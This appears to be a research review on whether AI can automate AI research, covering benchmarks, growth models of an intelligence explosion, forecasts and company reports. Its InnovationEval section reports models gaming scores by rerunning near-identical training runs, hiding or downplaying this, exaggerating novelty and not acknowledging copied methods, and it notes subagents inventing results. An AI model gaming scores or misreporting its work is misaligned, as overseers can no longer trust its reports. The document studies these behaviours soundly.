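The first round seems to have improved the papers, or at least led both programs to rate them higher. The second round raised only ScholarPeer's ratings, which suggests the system had begun to fit its papers to that reviewer.

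The human evaluation is more informative because automated reviewers can be lenient. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted human-written papers and, on average, rated the two groups equal overall. They preferred ScientistTwo's choice of benchmarks and comparisons but rated the human papers' methods very slightly higher.

This is strong evidence that AI can improve on published methods, but the original researchers had already found a problem worth solving, shown that progress on it was possible, and settled how to measure that progress. A system that starts from there doesn't have to work out whether a question is badly posed or a benchmark measures the wrong thing. The problems also came only from successful papers, whereas researchers don't know in advance which projects will succeed.

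### Rediscovering a hidden method

InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, also has a fixed score, but the agent needs a bigger idea. It has to invent a post-training method as good as a recent human one that it has never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours, but no internet access.

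Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, the legitimate part of the method achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so this result may understate what the company's models can do.

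Both models also exploited chance by repeating nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method does nothing. Repeating runs this way was probably reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure. The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were.

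Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the task no longer tested whether they could invent the method. Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO, which it did not acknowledge. The Fable models had trouble making SDPO work even when they knew the idea. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments, and Fable 5 fell short of the original result when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

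The test has so far covered only one method, SDPO, which Epoch chose after it had already succeeded. This makes it a demanding standard, and most human attempts at a new training method would probably fall short of it too.

### Open-ended questions

Kirgis and colleagues used shadow evaluations, in which researchers grade an agent's work on the question from their own unpublished paper, rather than a fixed score. They chose two submissions to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and separate GPU credits.

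The authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the data-shift paper a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they did not help with the research itself. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

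Kirgis and colleagues blame five failings, starting with poor judgment about what a publishable paper needs. The agents drew conclusions from small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand. They also responded to criticism without much creativity, mostly adding caveats and narrowing their claims even though their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. They rarely abandoned a failing approach to start again. On the data-shift question, the agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agents also managed resources badly, leaving more than half of their model credits unspent. Finally, they lost track of their instructions over time, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

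Their initial ideas were reasonable, and both graders noticed that the ideas resembled their own early approaches. The problems began when those ideas failed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an earlier experiment with a similar outcome. Reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers, but the advantage disappeared once experts carried out the ideas.

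To check whether the model or the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent did find a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have influenced how they designed the test and read the logs. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing. Still, scores of 1 and 2 are so low that a modest bias would probably not have changed the verdict.

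### Why the results differ

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which seems hard to reconcile with Epoch's results. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. The model is unlikely to explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol was used in both tests. It left its repeated runs out of its write-up for Epoch, but honestly reported a negative result on the data-shift question.

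The task is a more likely explanation. Epoch's agents had to raise a score, and they could do so easily by repeating runs. The shadow evaluations had no such score, and Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its subagents. But a fixed score does not always lead to cheating. In TasteVal, the final score came from a hidden test set, and an AI auditor examined every run. The auditor found no reward hacking in the leading models' final submissions.

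The studies also left different parts of research to the AI. *TastyBench*, an earlier project on research judgment, distinguishes strategic taste (picking a problem) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). TasteVal measures only tactical taste. Models' strategic judgment may be weaker. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and researchers agree with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

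Even tactical taste seems to depend on having a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the model in versions of four tasks, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts never attempted these harder versions. But the drop fits the poor results of the shadow evaluations, where the agents also had to decide what counted as progress.

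A missing score cannot be the whole explanation, because InnovationEval had one and the agents still failed. How big an idea the task requires probably matters too. ScientistTwo could succeed with a modest improvement on working code, and TasteVal's models could do well by combining known methods. Matching SDPO took a much better idea and the skill to make it work. An agent can run hundreds of experiments without help, as those in the shadow evaluations did, and still lack that skill.

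Some of the gap may also come from the age of the models. Opus 4.8, which ran the main shadow evaluations, was less efficient than the best experts in TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84, while the newer Opus 5.5 was more than twice as efficient. Newer models might also do better on open-ended questions, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. They say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of it is improving results on known measures, agents could speed it up considerably before they can write a good paper on an open question.

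## Growth models and company reports behind forecasts of rapid AI progress

Forecasters single out AI R&D because it is the one kind of work whose automation directly increases the supply of automated workers. If AI takes over AI research, better software lets the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, who then improve the software again. Automating accounting, by contrast, makes accounting cheaper without adding AI workers. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) quote a typical version of the argument, which is that robotics, medicine and law may take longer to automate, but automated AI researchers could solve whatever problems remain.

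The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion does not necessarily follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. According to METR (2026), an organization that measures AI abilities, some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution of AI to its own development, while others use it only for development without humans.

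### The basic model

Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Let E be research effort. A standard growth model from economics then gives

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to extra effort, which is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed human staff, growth slows as A rises, so steady progress takes more and more researchers. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

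If AIs do the research, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run. E then rises in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 87% as long. If the first doubling takes three months, the one ten doublings later takes about three weeks. If λ − β is −0.2 instead, each doubling takes 115% as long as the one before, and the one ten doublings after the first takes a year.

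In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. This impossible result shows how much the model leaves out. It has no upper limit on how good software can get, and it leaves out the months needed to train a new AI model, the supply of data, and the computing power that experiments require. It also assumes that AI can do every part of the research and that nobody pauses to check the results. But it also leaves out growth in the number of chips, which would speed up progress.

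Past growth rates provide a rough estimate of λ/β. When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the ratio 1, exactly on the dividing line. But the estimates of software progress they list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would give ratios from about 0.4 to 2.1 with the same growth in effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which is possible, but the data fit the opposite view about as well.

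### Whether computing power would stop the feedback

The main objection is that AI research runs on experiments, and experiments need chips. A million AI researchers with no more chips than before might spend most of their time waiting for results. One simple formula for this is

R = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K)

where R is research output, L is research labor and K is computing power. With L and K both at 1, R is 1. If K stays at 1, ten times as much labor raises R to 1.82 and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited labor only raises R to 2.

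This formula belongs to a family in which a parameter, ρ, sets how easily labor can replace computing power. It is the case where ρ is −1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out how much the limit depends on ρ:

| ρ | Maximum speed-up with computing power fixed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 0 | no limit |

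Writers at Epoch AI, whose post Forethought quotes, took a value near −0.4 from a study of labor and capital in American manufacturing. They concluded that a takeoff driven by software alone would fizzle out before software became even ten times as efficient. They said they knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, replies that the manufacturing data cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labor to capital, whereas a takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. He adds that the data cover the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter. He also argues that AI researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the bad ones early. The TasteVal result, in which a model needed less than half the computing time of the best experts to reach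 the same scores, supports this last point, at least for tasks with a clear score.

Davidson also argues that better algorithms let experiments use less computing power, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips does not. A skeptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models. Davidson replies that algorithms have kept improving even though the world can run fewer of those experiments than ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. This point is good but not decisive, since the number of researchers also grew enormously over those years, which may have hidden the bottleneck.

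Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, largely because a maximum speed-up below ten seems implausible. The evidence for this view is limited to Davidson's own reasoning about what abundant researchers could do and conversations with people in the field. Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

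The direct evidence is no better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. If computing power can easily replace labor, companies should buy much more of it per employee as it gets cheaper relative to wages. They measured this response as an elasticity of substitution, where a value above 1 means that the two replace each other easily and a value below 1 means that a shortage of one limits what the other can contribute. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, but −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models. The second estimate is effectively zero, which means no substitution.

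Neither number deserves much weight. There were only 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu, lacking better data, assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. In the second calculation, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The assumption may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, though the two sources may define research and training differently.

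More chips may also be needed to benefit from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. If so, an AI could discover excellent algorithms that do little good until someone builds the data centers to use them. There may also be limits to how much researchers can do in parallel, which would mean a low λ in the basic model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 Epoch AI report in which Phil Trammell argues that such limits could delay a runaway even after AI has automated R&D.

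### The forecasts and their milestones

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a leading American company automating coding and then AI research in 2027. Its forecasts centered on a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The scenario was faster than some of its authors expected; Eli Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was 2030. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* shows that the authors moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026.

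AI Futures Project now forecasts a slightly weaker milestone, the Automated Coder. It defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August 2026, AI Futures Project said its dates had moved slightly earlier again. All these dates assume that only technical limits slow progress.

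The project's simplest method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

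Small changes in the inputs move this date a lot. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks its figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029. Starting from 2 but with a doubling time of 3.5 months, which is what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, gives November 2027.

Kokotajlo finds it encouraging that two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and say they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, which weakens the agreement as evidence. They also found that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the original scenario. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

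Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from a later milestone, the full automation of AI research, and gives no date for it. Its version of the milestone replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labor. The median estimate is that software progress would at first become eight times as fast, so the forecast already assumes steeply diminishing returns. After that, the outcome depends on a version of λ/β adjusted for the role of computing power. Forethought's range for it is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which leads to these estimates:

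- a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year
- a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would happen in less than one year

Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers. The model sets ρ at 0, which removes any hard limit from computing power, and Davidson has said this is probably a bit too generous. But it also assumes that the number of chips stops growing, which is too pessimistic.

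Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already accelerate with no growth in human labor or training compute. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the index, and that a 1% gain in research effort eventually raises software efficiency by 1%. Given these estimates, the feedback between AI ability and research productivity sustains itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least about 15%.

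METR compares this threshold with the productivity gains that Anthropic's engineers report. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers later reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. The true number is likely below 9%, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and labor is only part of research. But the calculation averages over more than a year in which the effect was growing, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold. METR says that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

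Even if AI progress accelerates, the acceleration could be brief. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the low branches. Cunningham and colleagues add that some parts of AI have little room to improve. For example, if code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can make it at most twice as fast.

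Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the skeptics. They helped run the shadow evaluations, in which agents did the engineering well but failed to answer open research questions. Their team, Kirgis and colleagues, argues that forecasts of explosive progress depend on AI doing AI research, and that there is very little evidence on whether AI can do open-ended research. Many forecasts assume that researchers will hand entire projects to agents and build on the results, which is close to what the shadow evaluations tested. The objection is strongest against forecasts that depend on full automation arriving soon.

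AI companies have dates of their own. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company aims for an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees at least a 60% chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. These dates look similar to Kokotajlo's, but they are for different events:

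| Milestone | Who | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | mid-2028 or slightly earlier (median) |
| Automated Coder | Lifland | mid-2030 or slightly earlier (median) |
| Automated AI researcher, under human supervision | OpenAI | March 2028 (target) |
| AI that fully trains its successor | Clark | end of 2028 (at least 60% likely) |
| Full automation of AI research | Davidson | no date |
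| Acceleration without more labor or chips | Cunningham | no date; probably not happening yet |

### What the companies report about themselves

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI per day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

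eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs all night and fails still adds to the total. OpenAI reports that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but they also had many more chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from AI.

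Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark in June 2026, gives more direct measures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Favaro and Clark think the true gain was somewhat lower.

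Anthropic also has a standard test in which a model must make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these results do not mean that real training runs got 52 times faster.

In a test of judgment, Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path. A separate Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best evidence for acceleration. The trend is informative, but the 64% does not show that the model has better judgment than researchers, because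 Anthropic chose moments when the human had made a mistake. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Code written, time saved and research speed are three different quantities, and the gains usually shrink from one to the next. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or 1.78, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. With L = 1.78 and computing power fixed at 1, the earlier formula gives a research output of 1.28, so research speeds up by only 28%. The shares in this example are made up.

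Extra code may not even save time. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says that AI often does work that would otherwise not have happened, and probably no one would have spent four years on those fixes. They have some value, but much less than four years of saved work. Anthropic has also found that human review has become a bottleneck, since engineers cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

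Favaro and Clark argue that AI would speed up research even if it never learned to choose good problems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This argument is the best reply to the skeptics, and AI probably already saves Anthropic's researchers a lot of time. Whether the savings compound depends on computing power and on how fast the easy improvements run out.

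Companies also choose which results to publish. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but that this does not appear in the 81-page safety report on the release. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide R&D spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to grow more slowly than its usage figures, and it has not said how much research has sped up.
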